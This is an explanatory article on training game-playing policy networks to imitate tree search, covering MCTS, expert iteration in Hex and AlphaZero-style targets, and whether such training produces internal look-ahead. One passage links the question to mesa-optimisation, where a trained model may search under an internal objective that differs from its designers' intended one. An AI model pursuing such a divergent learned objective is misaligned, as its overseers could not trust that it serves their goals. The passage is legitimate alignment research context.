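# Training policy networks to imitate tree search, and whether this teaches them to look ahead

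## Policies, tree search and the question of internal look-ahead

Programs that play chess or Go can choose a move by search or with a neural network. A search works through possible continuations and compares where they lead. A neural network takes in the position once and rates every legal move without playing out any continuation. Since 2017, the best-known game-playing systems have combined the two. They run a tree search guided by a network from each position, then train the network to predict the search's results. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero work this way, as does expert iteration, a method that other researchers proposed independently.

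The resulting network can play well with the search switched off, but we can't tell from its playing strength how it picks its moves. It may have learned many patterns that usually go with good moves, and it may also have learned to work out future moves inside its layers, which would make it a kind of search program itself. To discuss whether training on search results makes this internal look-ahead more likely, we need some vocabulary for algorithms, loss functions and the insides of trained networks.

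### Policy and value networks

In each position (state) *s*, a player picks a legal action *a*. A policy gives each legal action a probability of being picked. The return is the player's final score, which in a board game is usually +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A value function estimates the expected return from a state, and a Q-value, Q(s,a), estimates the return from taking action *a* in state *s*.

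A policy network computes a probability for each move, and a value network estimates the expected result. One network often does both. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, in which a single network with parameters θ maps a position s to a pair (p, v) = f_θ(s), where p is the list of move probabilities and v is a single number for the expected result. The two outputs come from separate "heads" on a shared body. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and it uses the same number of layers however hard the position is. The raw policy is the policy network playing alone, with one forward pass per move.

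A tree search builds a new policy for each position, and that policy applies nowhere else, while a learned policy draws on past experience and carries over to new positions (Kemmerling, Lütticke and Schmitt, 2023, *Beyond Games*). The learned policy takes a lot of computation to train but little to use. A plain tree search needs no training, but every decision takes a lot of computation.

### One simulation of Monte Carlo tree search

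Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. The root is the current position, and each edge is an action leading to another position. Every edge stores a visit count N, a total value W, a mean value Q = W/N and a prior P, the probability the policy network gave that action. A simulation has four steps: selection, expansion, evaluation and backup.

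Selection starts at the root and walks down the tree. At each position *s* it takes the action

argmax over a of [ Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s,a)) ]

where ΣN is the number of visits to all actions at *s* together and c is a constant. This is the PUCT rule. The first term favours actions that have turned out well so far. The second is an exploration bonus. It is large for actions with a high prior and few visits, it shrinks as an action collects visits of its own, and it creeps up again while the search is busy elsewhere. Early in a search the prior therefore does most of the steering, and later the Q-values take over. The constant c sets how long the bonus matters.

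An older rule called UCT has no prior. Its bonus is c · √(ln N(s) / N(s,a)), which is infinite for an untried action, so the search must try every action once before it repeats any. This takes many simulations on a full-size Go board, which has 362 possible moves, whereas PUCT lets the search leave most of them untried.

Expansion happens when the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The search adds the position and, in the evaluation step, runs the network on it once. The network's move probabilities become the priors on the new edges, and v becomes the estimate of how the game will go from there. Earlier forms of MCTS got this estimate from a rollout, which played the game to its end quickly and often randomly. If the game is over in the new position, the search uses the actual result instead of v.

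Backup passes the estimate v back to the root along the path chosen during selection. On each edge, it adds one to N and v to W, then sets Q to the new mean. In a two-player game, a good position for one side is bad for the other, so the value changes sign at every turn on the way up, as *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) specifies.

Suppose, for example, that a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that c is 1. The search has run 16 simulations, 12 through A, 3 through B and 1 through C, and their Q-values are 0.10, 0.40 and −0.20. The square root of 16 is 4, so the bonus is 0.7 · 4/13 ≈ 0.22 for A and 0.20 for each of the others. The totals are 0.32, 0.60 and 0.00. Simulation 17 goes through B because it has the highest total, although the network gave A a much higher prior. If the new position scores 0.6 for the player at the root, B's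 Q-value rises to (1.2 + 0.6)/4 = 0.45, and simulation 18 also goes through B.

Q is the average of all the values the search has found below an action. Classical chess engines instead use alpha-beta search, which returns the value of the line in which both sides play their best moves (the minimax value). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) suggests that averaging suits neural networks better, because errors in individual evaluations tend to cancel, whereas minimax carries the largest errors to the root.

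### From visit counts to a training signal

When the simulations run out, the search has a visit count N for each action at the root. The visit distribution gives each action's share of the simulations. A temperature τ can sharpen this distribution by making each probability proportional to N^(1/τ). At τ = 1 the shares stay the same, and as τ approaches 0 all the weight goes to the most visited action. According to *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), earlier work by Grill and colleagues showed that visit counts track the solution of a regularised optimisation problem, which rewards high Q-values while keeping the policy close to a reference.

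The distribution that the policy network learns to match is the search target, here written π. The usual measure of mismatch is cross-entropy:

H(π, p) = −Σ π(a) log p(a)

The cross-entropy between the target π and the network's output p is large when the network gives a low probability to an action that the target favours. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖p) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/p(a)), equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of π. Since the entropy of π does not depend on the network's output, lowering one measure lowers the other by the same amount. The KL divergence is zero exactly when p = π.

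Suppose that after 800 simulations the shares in the example stand at 0.20 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.05 for C. Against the priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 the cross-entropy is about 1.39 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). About 0.69 of that is the target's own entropy, which no network can remove, and the remaining 0.7 is KL divergence. A training step moves the network's scores in proportion to π − p, so up for B and down for A and C. The signal contains nothing else. The replies that led the search away from A leave no trace in it. (AlphaZero's full loss also has a term for the value head and a penalty on large weights.)

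Researchers mostly measure a network's playing strength with Elo ratings, which are calculated from game results and are meaningful only relative to each other. A player rated R₁ has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)) against a player rated R₂, with a draw counting as half a win. A player with a 200-point lead should therefore score roughly three points in four games. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and at 3,055 with the raw policy alone. If taken literally, this gap of 2,130 points means that the raw policy would score about one point in 200,000 games. Ratings that far apart depend on chains of intermediate opponents rather than direct matches, but search clearly added a great deal to what a single forward pass could do.

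### Policy iteration

Searching and training form a loop that approximates policy iteration, a classic algorithm that alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation estimates how good the current policy is from each state, and policy improvement uses those estimates to choose better actions. In a small problem, a table can hold the exact answer for every state. Go and chess have far too many positions for a table, so a network has to approximate the answers.

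Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's training as a loop of policy improvement and evaluation. In the improvement step, MCTS uses the network's current policy as its prior and produces a visit distribution that usually picks much stronger moves. Training then "projects" this stronger policy back into the set of functions that the network can represent. Evaluation happens in parallel. The program plays games against itself, using the search to choose moves, and the value head learns to predict the results. The updated network gives the next searches better priors and evaluations, which improves the training targets.

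Search improves the policy, and training stores the improvement in the network so that the next search doesn't have to rediscover it. Some of the improvement is lost, because AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training, each of which could call the network, and the policy head has to approximate the result in a single call. The question is what kind of computation best approximates that result.

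### Search outside the network and look-ahead inside it

External search, the procedure described so far, uses hand-written code that contains the rules of the game, stores the tree and calls the network repeatedly. Internal look-ahead is computation within a single forward pass that represents future moves or positions and uses them to choose the current move. If a network carries information about later moves but that information doesn't affect its output, it doesn't count as look-ahead.

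*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a puzzle in which White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then mates with a rook on h4. A network could find the knight move with a heuristic, judging from features of the present board that similar sacrifices near a king often work. It could also look ahead, representing the rook's arrival on h4 and rating the knight move more highly as a result. The output is the same in either case, so telling them apart requires examining and altering the network's internal activations.

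Distances into the future are best counted in plies. A ply is one move by one player, so a full move in chess is two plies. Jenner and colleagues use "move" to mean a ply, so in their terms the rook move in the puzzle is the third move, two plies after the knight's.

Look-ahead is a weaker notion than search, because a network may follow one line of play without comparing it with others. Jenner and colleagues reserve the word "search" for that comparison, which they did not test for. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network they studied, the policy network of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, considers several lines. Look-ahead does not always determine which move the network prefers. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes positions where this network internally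 represents the winning continuation but still ends up preferring a different move.

The question also interests people outside game programming because it bears on mesa-optimisation, a term introduced in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019). A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that itself searches over possible outputs or plans, scoring them by an objective represented inside it. Training produces that objective indirectly, so it may differ from the one the programmers specified. The paper uses chess as an example. A strong network without external search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search, while hard-coded MCTS might reduce the benefit of doing so. Both points apply to a policy network trained on search results, because the loss scores its raw output but the network works inside a hard-coded search. Following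 a single line of play would not by itself make the network a mesa-optimiser.

### Imitating results and imitating traces

Training on visit distributions is result imitation, in which the network learns from the search's output but not its steps. Trace imitation trains on the steps as well, as in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (2022). Ordinary imitation learning copies the expert's action. Procedure cloning also uses the expert's intermediate computations, which can go into the training data when the expert is an algorithm, such as a planner. A sequence model learns to predict those computations in order and, when it has to act, generates them before giving the action. On navigation, manipulation and game tasks, this generalised much better to changed environments than other improvements on plain imitation did, but it required more computation for each decision.

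A model trained on search traces learns look-ahead from examples in the data and can spread the work over many forward passes, writing down each step and reading it back. Its success is therefore weak evidence about what happens within a single pass. A network trained to imitate only the results of search has to do any look-ahead within one pass, and has to learn how without seeing an example.

### Pressure

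We can define the pressure that result imitation puts on a network towards that discovery as a difference between two losses. For a given search target, distribution of training positions and network size, L₀ is the lowest average cross-entropy that a network can reach without internal look-ahead, and L₁ is the lowest it can reach with internal look-ahead. The pressure is L₀ − L₁. The target's entropy is part of both losses and cancels, so the pressure is also a difference in KL divergence. If the pressure is positive, look-ahead allows a lower loss, and if it is zero or negative, heuristics use the same capacity at least as well.

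Because the loss is averaged over positions, look-ahead can be decisive in some positions and still reduce the loss only slightly. If it lowers the loss by 0.7 nats in one position out of twenty and has no effect in the rest, the average falls by 0.035 nats. Whether a network learns to look ahead also depends on its size. A very large network might store enough patterns to make look-ahead nearly redundant, while a very shallow one lacks the layers to follow a line of play.

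A positive pressure does not guarantee that look-ahead appears. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, and Hubinger and colleagues note that it can miss a better algorithm if the intermediate networks perform badly, an issue they discuss as reachability. Finding internal look-ahead also does not establish that this pressure produced it, since the network might have acquired it under a quite different training target. No one can calculate L₀ or L₁ for a network of realistic size, so the available evidence is indirect. It comes from examining the internals of trained networks and from comparing networks that learned from different targets.

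## Expert iteration in the game of Hex

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration and used it to train a network to play the board game Hex. The expert is a tree search, and the apprentice is a policy network that learns to imitate it. The apprentice then guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger and gives the apprentice better play to imitate. Because the expert improves during training, it can start out mediocre, whereas ordinary imitation learning needs an expert that already plays well. AlphaGo Zero uses much the same training loop, and researchers have since applied expert iteration to language models.

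In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the top edge to the bottom with an unbroken chain, and White tries to connect the left edge to the right. Stones never leave the board and a game can't end in a draw. All the experiments in the 2017 paper used a 9×9 board.

### The loop

Each iteration has four steps:

1. The current apprentice plays games against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
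2. The expert searches from each of these positions and returns a target, such as the move it would play.
3. A new apprentice trains on the pairs of positions and targets.
4. The new apprentice goes into the tree search, and the result is the next expert.

The first expert in Hex was MCTS without any network. It ran 10,000 simulations per move and evaluated new positions with random rollouts. The apprentice was a convolutional network with 13 layers. To guide later searches, Anthony, Tian and Barber added a bonus to the UCT rule:

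UCT(s,a) + w · p(a|s) / (N(s,a) + 1)

Here p(a|s) is the apprentice's probability for the move and w is a constant. As in PUCT, the bonus shrinks as a move is visited more often. The best value found for w was about 100, which is close to the average number of simulations per move at the root.

The batch version of the algorithm discards its data after each iteration. This is wasteful because the searches take up most of the running time, so the online version keeps earlier data and adds to it. Without step 4, the online version would be the same as DAgger, an older imitation method in which the apprentice picks the positions and a fixed expert labels them.

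### Chosen-action and tree-policy targets

The expert's search ends with a visit count for every legal move, and there is more than one way to turn these counts into a target. A chosen-action target keeps only the most visited move, a*. The loss in a position is

L_CAT = −log p(a*|s)

Earlier researchers had used this target to imitate MCTS on Atari games, and their network fell well short of the search even with 800,000 examples. Anthony, Tian and Barber proposed tree-policy targets, which use the whole visit distribution:

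L_TPT = −Σ [N(s,a)/N(s)] log p(a|s)

This is the cross-entropy with the visit distribution at temperature 1. The chosen-action target is the limit of that distribution as the temperature goes to 0.

Suppose that a search gives 49% of its simulations to move X, 48% to Y and 3% to Z. One network puts 90% of its probability on Y, another puts 90% on Z, and each splits the rest equally between the other two moves. The chosen-action loss is 3.00 nats for both networks, because both give X only 5%. The tree-policy loss is 1.61 nats for the network that prefers Y and 2.91 for the one that prefers Z, so it penalizes a network much less for preferring a move that the search rated nearly equal to X than for preferring one that the search rejected.

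To compare the targets, Anthony, Tian and Barber trained one network on each, using the same 100,000 positions. The networks were about equally good at predicting the search's move. The chosen-action network ranked it first in 47.0% of positions and among its top three in 65.4%, against 47.7% and 65.7% for the tree-policy network. (The paper labels these figures as errors, but a top-three error can't be larger than a top-one error, so they must be accuracies.) In play, however, the tree-policy network was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo, which corresponds to an expected score of about 57%. Both networks always played their most probable move, so the difference did not come from one of them playing more randomly. The effect is modest, and it was larger in the paper's first version, before the experiment was repeated more accurately.

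Anthony, Tian and Barber attribute the gain to the cost-sensitivity of the tree-policy loss. A network with limited capacity can't get every decision right, and this loss directs that capacity to the decisions that matter. Their other reason applies only inside the expert iteration loop, where the next search will use the apprentice's probabilities for all moves, including ones the current expert never plays, so the ranking of the alternatives matters too.

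However, visit counts reflect exploration as well as move quality, because MCTS deliberately tries inferior moves. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates*, point out that a network trained to match visit counts will tend to copy this exploration. They wanted policies from which people could extract strategies, so they trained on the search's value estimates instead. For single-player problems, *Single-Agent Optimization Through Policy Iteration Using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) returns to a target that puts all the weight on one move. Because there is no opponent to refute it, a good line of play remains available once the search has found it, even if few simulations went through it.

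The choice between the two targets probably matters less for internal look-ahead than for playing strength. The targets differ most when the search rates several moves about equally. When a single reply refutes a natural-looking move, the search mostly stops exploring that move, so both targets give it little or no weight. A network that could detect the refutation would therefore lower its loss under either target.

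### From apprentice to stronger expert

The tree-policy network then went through three more rounds of DAgger, each with 100,000 new positions, and gained another 120 Elo. It won 87 of 162 games (54%) against the MCTS it had learned from. That is too few games to distinguish the result from an even match, but the network used one forward pass per move, while the MCTS used 10,000 simulations.

Putting this network into the search made a much larger difference. The guided search won 97% of its games against plain MCTS with the same number of simulations. The network halved the search's speed, but doubling the simulations of plain MCTS raised its score only to 56%, so the extra time explains little of the gain.

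Anthony, Tian and Barber next compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, which learns from game results without any search. In REINFORCE, a policy plays whole games against itself, and training makes the winner's moves more probable and the loser's moves less probable. The original AlphaGo had used essentially this method to improve its policy network. Expert iteration and REINFORCE both started from the best network of the imitation experiments. Batch expert iteration ran for three iterations of 243,000 moves each, while the online versions added 24,300 moves at a time. Expert iteration produced stronger raw policies in less training time, and the online versions did better than the batch version.

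Barber's blog post *Learning From Scratch by Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning* offers an explanation. Ordinary self-play reinforces a move if it beats one opponent, the current network. MCTS recommends a move only if the search finds no good answer to it, so the apprentice learns moves that work against many different replies.

The 2017 comparison is better read as a win over REINFORCE than over search-free learning in general, because newer results in Hex are less favourable to tree search. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) trained a value network for 7×7 Hex without tree search. The target for each position was the best value that the network gave to any position one move ahead. The program also looked only one move ahead when playing. It made fewer errors against a perfect opponent than their AlphaZero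 did at any search budget from 32 to 512 simulations, and it won about 69% of games against the 512-simulation version. The method remained weaker than a search-based program in Othello and 9×9 Go, and Boige and colleagues say that their results do not show that MCTS is unnecessary.

For the final test, Anthony, Tian and Barber trained the network for longer, added a value head, and played the resulting program against MoHex 1.0, which combines MCTS with hand-written mathematical knowledge of Hex. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Games Olympiad tournament in Hex since 2009. With 10,000 simulations per move, the new program won 75.3% of games when MoHex had the same number, 59.3% when MoHex had 100,000, and 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds per move and could use its endgame solver. These games tested the network and the search together, so they provide little evidence about how well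 the policy plays without search.

### What the apprentice has to compute

The expert explores from a single position and finds strong sequences of moves. The apprentice generalises what the expert found to the whole range of positions and makes it quickly available to later searches. Anthony, Tian and Barber compare this to dual-process theory in psychology, in which slow, deliberate reasoning trains fast intuition. Their description implies that the apprentice has no look-ahead of its own, but none of their experiments examined what happens inside the network.

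Under this division of labour, the apprentice has to produce good moves in positions that no search has visited, so it can't simply store the expert's answers. Whether a move is good depends on the replies to it. The apprentice could find good moves by looking ahead internally or by using heuristics.

Hex has many patterns that can serve as heuristics. The simplest is the bridge, in which two stones of the same colour have two empty cells between them, and either cell would connect them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player takes the other. A search finds that the stones can be connected by trying the opponent's move in each cell and finding the reply. A network that recognises the bridge can reach the same result without representing any future move.

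There is some evidence that networks pick up such patterns from search. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues studied an AlphaZero program for 9×9 Hex at 21 points in its training. They tested for nine concepts, including the bridge. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect each concept from the network's activations, and behavioural tests that put the program in positions where it would lose unless it used the concept correctly. Performance on the behavioural tests began to improve before probe accuracy did, and MCTS passed the tests earlier in training than the policy network alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that new concepts seem to appear first in the search, and that the network then learns them as it is trained to match the search.

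This fits the division of labour well, but the evidence is correlational, because they did not alter the network's representation of a bridge to see whether its play changed. A network that has absorbed patterns could also still look ahead in other parts of its computation. They also found that concepts relevant to an immediate win were easiest to detect in the last layers, and longer-term ones in the middle layers. They suggest, among other explanations, that the short-term concepts need more information from across the board and therefore take more layers to compute.

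The network doesn't seem to need much depth to play 9×9 Hex well, at least with some help from search. The program that Lovering and colleagues studied came from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, for which Jones (2021) trained about 200 Hex networks of different sizes. A network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons was enough for perfect play when combined with a 64-node search. So few layers leave little room for following a line of play step by step. The search may have supplied any missing look-ahead, so the raw policy could still have benefited from looking ahead itself. But when a small, shallow network and a short search are enough, training probably puts little pressure on the network to learn look-ahead.

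### Policy Gradient Search

The expert in expert iteration doesn't have to build a tree. MCTS stores statistics for each position separately, so it works only if simulations return to the same positions many times. They rarely do in problems with very many actions or with random events. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) replaced the tree with a temporary copy of the policy network that keeps learning during play.

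The search starts each game with a fresh copy of the trained network. In every simulation, the PUCT rule picks the first move and the copy picks the rest, for both sides. The simulation stops once its sequence of moves is one that the search has not tried before. The value network then rates the final position, s_L, and a REINFORCE step updates the copy's parameters θ:

θ ← θ + α · V(s_L) · Σ ∇ log p_θ(a_i|s_i)

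The sum runs over the moves that the copy picked, and α is a learning rate. Later simulations therefore draw on what earlier ones found, even in positions that are new to the search. To save time, only the policy head changes, which reduces the computation in the backward pass by a factor of more than 100. The search target is still the share of simulations that went through each move at the root.

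Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues compared Policy Gradient Search with MCTS and with plain Monte Carlo search, which is Policy Gradient Search with the learning rate set to zero. With the same network and 800 simulations per move, Policy Gradient Search was on average about 65 Elo stronger than plain Monte Carlo search and about 20 Elo weaker than MCTS. It did better when it updated only the network's head than when it updated the whole network. This suggests that the fixed body already computed most of the features needed to distinguish good moves from bad in the current game, and that the search mainly had to adjust their weights.

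The advantage of search over the raw policy shrank during training. For networks trained with Policy Gradient Search as the expert, adding MCTS raised playing strength by 481 Elo after 10 of the 450 training epochs, 244 about halfway through and 171 at the end. The network had apparently learned some of what search had been adding, although differences in strength may also become harder to detect as play on a small board nears perfection.

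They then ran expert iteration three times, once with each kind of search as the expert, and compared how well the resulting networks played without search. The network trained on MCTS was clearly the strongest, and the one trained on Policy Gradient Search came second, well ahead of the one trained on plain Monte Carlo search. All three runs used visit shares as the target, so a better search gave a better raw policy, and small differences between the experts added up over many iterations. The size of the gap between the top two is uncertain because later tests showed that the learning rate inside Policy Gradient Search was a poor choice for that run.

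When using its search, the program trained by Policy Gradient Search beat MoHex 2.0, a newer version of the earlier opponent, by 375 games to 273. It ran 800 simulations per move, while MoHex ran 10,000. The program trained with plain Monte Carlo search lost to MoHex 2.0 by 540 games to 108.

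## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: visit counts as the target

AlphaGo Zero applied much the same loop as expert iteration to full-size Go, starting from random weights and using no human games. AlphaZero then extended it to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In both programs, the policy network learns to match the visit distribution at the root of a tree search, which is the tree-policy target from the Hex experiments. Later work found a formula that this distribution approximates, and we can use the formula to calculate what a search adds to the network's prior.

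### The self-play loop

Silver and colleagues ran three processes in parallel to train AlphaGo Zero. The first played games, with the best network so far on both sides and 1,600 simulations before each move. For each move it stored the position s, the search probabilities π and, once the game was over, the result z for the player to move. The second process drew batches of 2,048 positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and trained the network to predict π and z from s. The third tested each new version of the network in 400 games against the current best, and a version that won more than 55% of them replaced the current best in self-play.

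The first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. Its network had 20 residual blocks, each a pair of convolutional layers whose output is added to the block's input. The second run lasted 40 days, produced 29 million games, and used a network with 40 blocks.

AlphaZero dropped the test matches. It trains a single network continually and uses the latest version to play the games. AlphaGo Zero also rotated and reflected each position to get eight training examples from one, but AlphaZero doesn't because the rules of chess and shogi lack those symmetries. AlphaGo Zero's value head estimated the chance of winning, while AlphaZero's predicts the expected result to account for draws.

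To vary the games, AlphaGo Zero chose its first 30 moves at random in proportion to their visit counts (temperature 1). After that, it always played the most visited move (temperature near 0). The paper's formulas also apply the temperature to the stored target, which, taken literally, would make it a chosen-action target from move 31 onwards, with all its weight on one move. However, Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, writes that AlphaZero and its replications take the target from the full distribution of simulations at the root. Wu's paper introduced KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns in much the same way.

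The loop also determines which positions the network trains on. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) points out that AlphaZero starts every game from the initial position and samples its moves only in the opening, so it explores little of the later game. Their variant, Go-Exploit, can start games from archived positions, and it learned from fewer samples than AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9×9 Go. The choice of positions matters for internal look-ahead because the training pressure towards it is an average over those positions. If both players' searches find a tactical trick in time to avoid it, positions where it works will be rare in the data.

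### The loss

Training lowers the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the value error. If the network predicts 0.6, the error is 2.56 if the player loses (z = −1) and 0.16 if the player wins (z = 1). The second term is the cross-entropy between the search target and the network's policy. AlphaGo Zero weighted these two terms equally. The third term penalises large network weights to prevent overfitting, with c = 0.0001.

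The policy target gives a probability for every legal move in every position, whereas the value target is a single result shared by all the positions in a game. Wu calls the value target highly data-limited, so KataGo's network also predicts the final score and which player will own each point on the board. Training can then correct the network on the specific regions it predicted wrongly.

Silver and colleagues tested the effect of sharing layers between the policy and value networks. They trained four architectures on the same self-play games, with shared or separate layers and with or without residual blocks. Sharing layers slightly reduced the accuracy of move prediction, but it lowered the value error and made the program about 600 Elo stronger when it played with search. They attributed this partly to needing less computation but mainly to a common representation that supports both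 tasks.

Any look-ahead in a network of this kind could come partly from the value loss as well as from the search target. Learning to predict the result of a game may also lead the network to represent likely future moves, and the policy head could then use that representation.

### Noise at the root

A search guided by a network might never try a good move that the network rates very low. AlphaGo Zero therefore adds random noise to the prior at the root, though nowhere else in the tree:

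P(s,a) = (1 − ε) · p(a) + ε · η(a)

Here ε is 0.25, and η is a list of probabilities drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, which is small enough that most of the weight in each draw falls on a handful of moves. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.001 and the noise gives it 0.2. Its prior rises to about 0.051, which makes its exploration bonus about fifty times as large. The search will then try the move and drop it if it turns out badly.

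AlphaZero uses a smaller parameter for games with more legal moves: 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go. KataGo sets it in each position to 0.03 · 361 divided by the number of legal moves.

Because the target is the visit distribution, it includes some of this noise. Trudeau and Bowling argue that this slows policy iteration, because the network learns from a weaker, exploratory policy. Wu observes that the noise nearly always picks bad moves, and that AlphaZero trains its policy to predict the simulations wasted on them.

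KataGo explores more than AlphaZero but removes the extra simulations from the policy target. Once a move at the root has received any simulations, the search gives it at least √(2 · P · N), where P is its noisy prior and N is the total number of simulations. A move with a prior of 0.05 therefore gets at least about 9 of the first 800. When the search ends, KataGo subtracts up to this minimum from every move except the most visited one, as long as the PUCT rule would not have chosen those simulations anyway. It also removes any move left with a single simulation. Wu calls this policy target pruning, and its main benefit is that the amount of exploration no longer determines the shape of the target.

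The noise probably has little effect on how strongly training favors looking ahead. No network can predict the noise from the board position, so the noise raises the lowest achievable loss whether or not the network looks ahead.

### What the target leaves out

A search of 1,600 simulations can add as many as 1,600 positions to its tree, each with its own evaluation, visit counts and Q-values. The policy target keeps only each move's share of the visits at the root, which in Go is at most 362 numbers. AlphaGo Zero reuses the part of the tree below the chosen move in the next search, but neither the tree nor the Q-values at the root enter the training data.

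The position after the chosen move also becomes a training example, with a target from its own search. Over many games, the network learns to judge positions all along a line of play. But the loss treats each example separately. The network would be looking ahead only if its forward pass on one position used what it had learned about later ones.

KataGo restores a small part of the missing information with an extra output that predicts the search target of the following turn, which amounts to predicting the opponent's reply. The cross-entropy of this prediction is added to the loss with a weight of 0.15. Wu added the output as a regulariser and reports a modest but clear benefit, but never uses it to choose moves. Training it directly rewards the network for representing something one ply ahead. It doesn't require the network to use that information when choosing the present move, so a good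 prediction of the reply wouldn't by itself count as look-ahead. The prediction also has to average over the player's likely moves, because the network isn't given the move the player will make.

One version of Go-Exploit stores positions from the search tree, whether or not they occurred in a game, and starts new games from them. The network therefore trains on positions that influenced earlier decisions, but the training data still doesn't show how those positions affected the decisions.

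### The formula behind the visit counts

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the visit distribution approximates the solution of an optimisation problem. Let p be the prior at the root, q the list of Q-values from the search, and y any distribution over the legal actions. The problem is to find the y that maximises

q · y − λ · KL(p‖y)

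The first part is the expected value of an action drawn from y. The second is a penalty for departing from the prior, and λ sets its size. Because the prior comes first in the KL divergence, the penalty becomes infinite if y gives zero probability to any action that has a positive prior. The solution is

y(a) = λ · p(a) / (α − q(a))

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It always lies above the highest Q-value, by at most λ. There is no closed formula for α in general, but the sum of the probabilities falls steadily as α rises, so a computer can find it quickly by bisection.

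The connection with the search comes from the PUCT rule. Let N be the number of simulations, K the number of legal actions and n(a) the number of visits to action *a*. Grill and colleagues define the visit share as (1 + n(a))/(K + N), with one extra visit per action to avoid dividing by zero. The PUCT score then becomes

q(a) + λ · p(a) / y(a), where y(a) is the visit share and λ = c · √N / (K + N)

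This is also the derivative of the objective with respect to y(a). At the maximum, the derivative must be the same for every action, and setting it equal to α gives the solution above. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) describes the solution as the policy that makes all the PUCT scores equal. The search always visits the action with the highest score, and each visit lowers that action's exploration bonus, so the scores move closer together over time.

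Grill and colleagues also prove that the action PUCT picks never has a larger share of the visits than the exact solution gives it, so visits go to actions that have had too few. If the Q-values stayed fixed and the solution did not change, no action's visit share would differ from the solution by more than (K − 1)/(K + N), where K is the number of actions and N the number of simulations. This bound is 0.013 for three actions and 150 simulations, but 0.18 for 362 actions and 1,600 simulations, so the approximation could be much rougher in Go.

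When N is large compared with K, λ is close to c/√N. The penalty therefore shrinks as the search goes on, though it never reaches zero, and the target depends less on the prior and more on the Q-values. Frankston and Howard illustrate this with two slot machines, one of which pays out less often. The search keeps visiting the worse machine, but that machine's share of the visits falls in proportion to 1/√N.

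Where the Q-values are equal, the formula returns the prior unchanged, so the network trains on its own output plus noise. Training can therefore encourage the network to look ahead only in positions where the search finds differences in value that the prior does not already reflect. Wu notes that the PUCT rule also preserves the prior when Q-values are equal, and informal tests suggested that this helps the policy to converge.

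### A worked example

Suppose that a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The search finds Q-values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, so the move that the network liked least is the best. With c = 1.25 and 150 simulations, λ is 1.25 · 12.25/153 ≈ 0.1. The condition for α is

0.07/(α − 0.5) + 0.02/(α − 0.5) + 0.01/(α − 0.9) = 1

which gives α ≈ 0.913. The target is then 0.07/0.413 ≈ 0.17 for A, 0.02/0.413 ≈ 0.05 for B and 0.01/0.013 ≈ 0.78 for C. In visits, this is about 25, 6 and 119. All three PUCT scores equal 0.913, as they should.

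If the Q-values stay the same, the target depends on the length of the search as follows.

| Simulations | λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the prior) | – | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| 150 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| 800 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

A remains three and a half times as probable as B throughout, because the search found no difference between them, so their ratio comes from the prior.

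### What it takes to predict the jump

The network's prior has a cross-entropy of 1.94 nats against the target from 150 simulations. The target's own entropy is 0.64 nats, so a better policy could remove the other 1.30. To do that, the network must raise C's probability from 0.10 to 0.78 without running the search. In effect, it must detect that C is worth 0.9 when the other moves are worth 0.5.

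How much computation this takes depends on why C is good. If the network's value head already rates the position after C at 0.9, looking one ply ahead is enough. If that position looks poor until several plies later, as with the knight sacrifice in the chess puzzle, the network needs deeper look-ahead or a good heuristic. The target is (0.17, 0.05, 0.78) in every case, so any computation that produces these numbers achieves a low loss.

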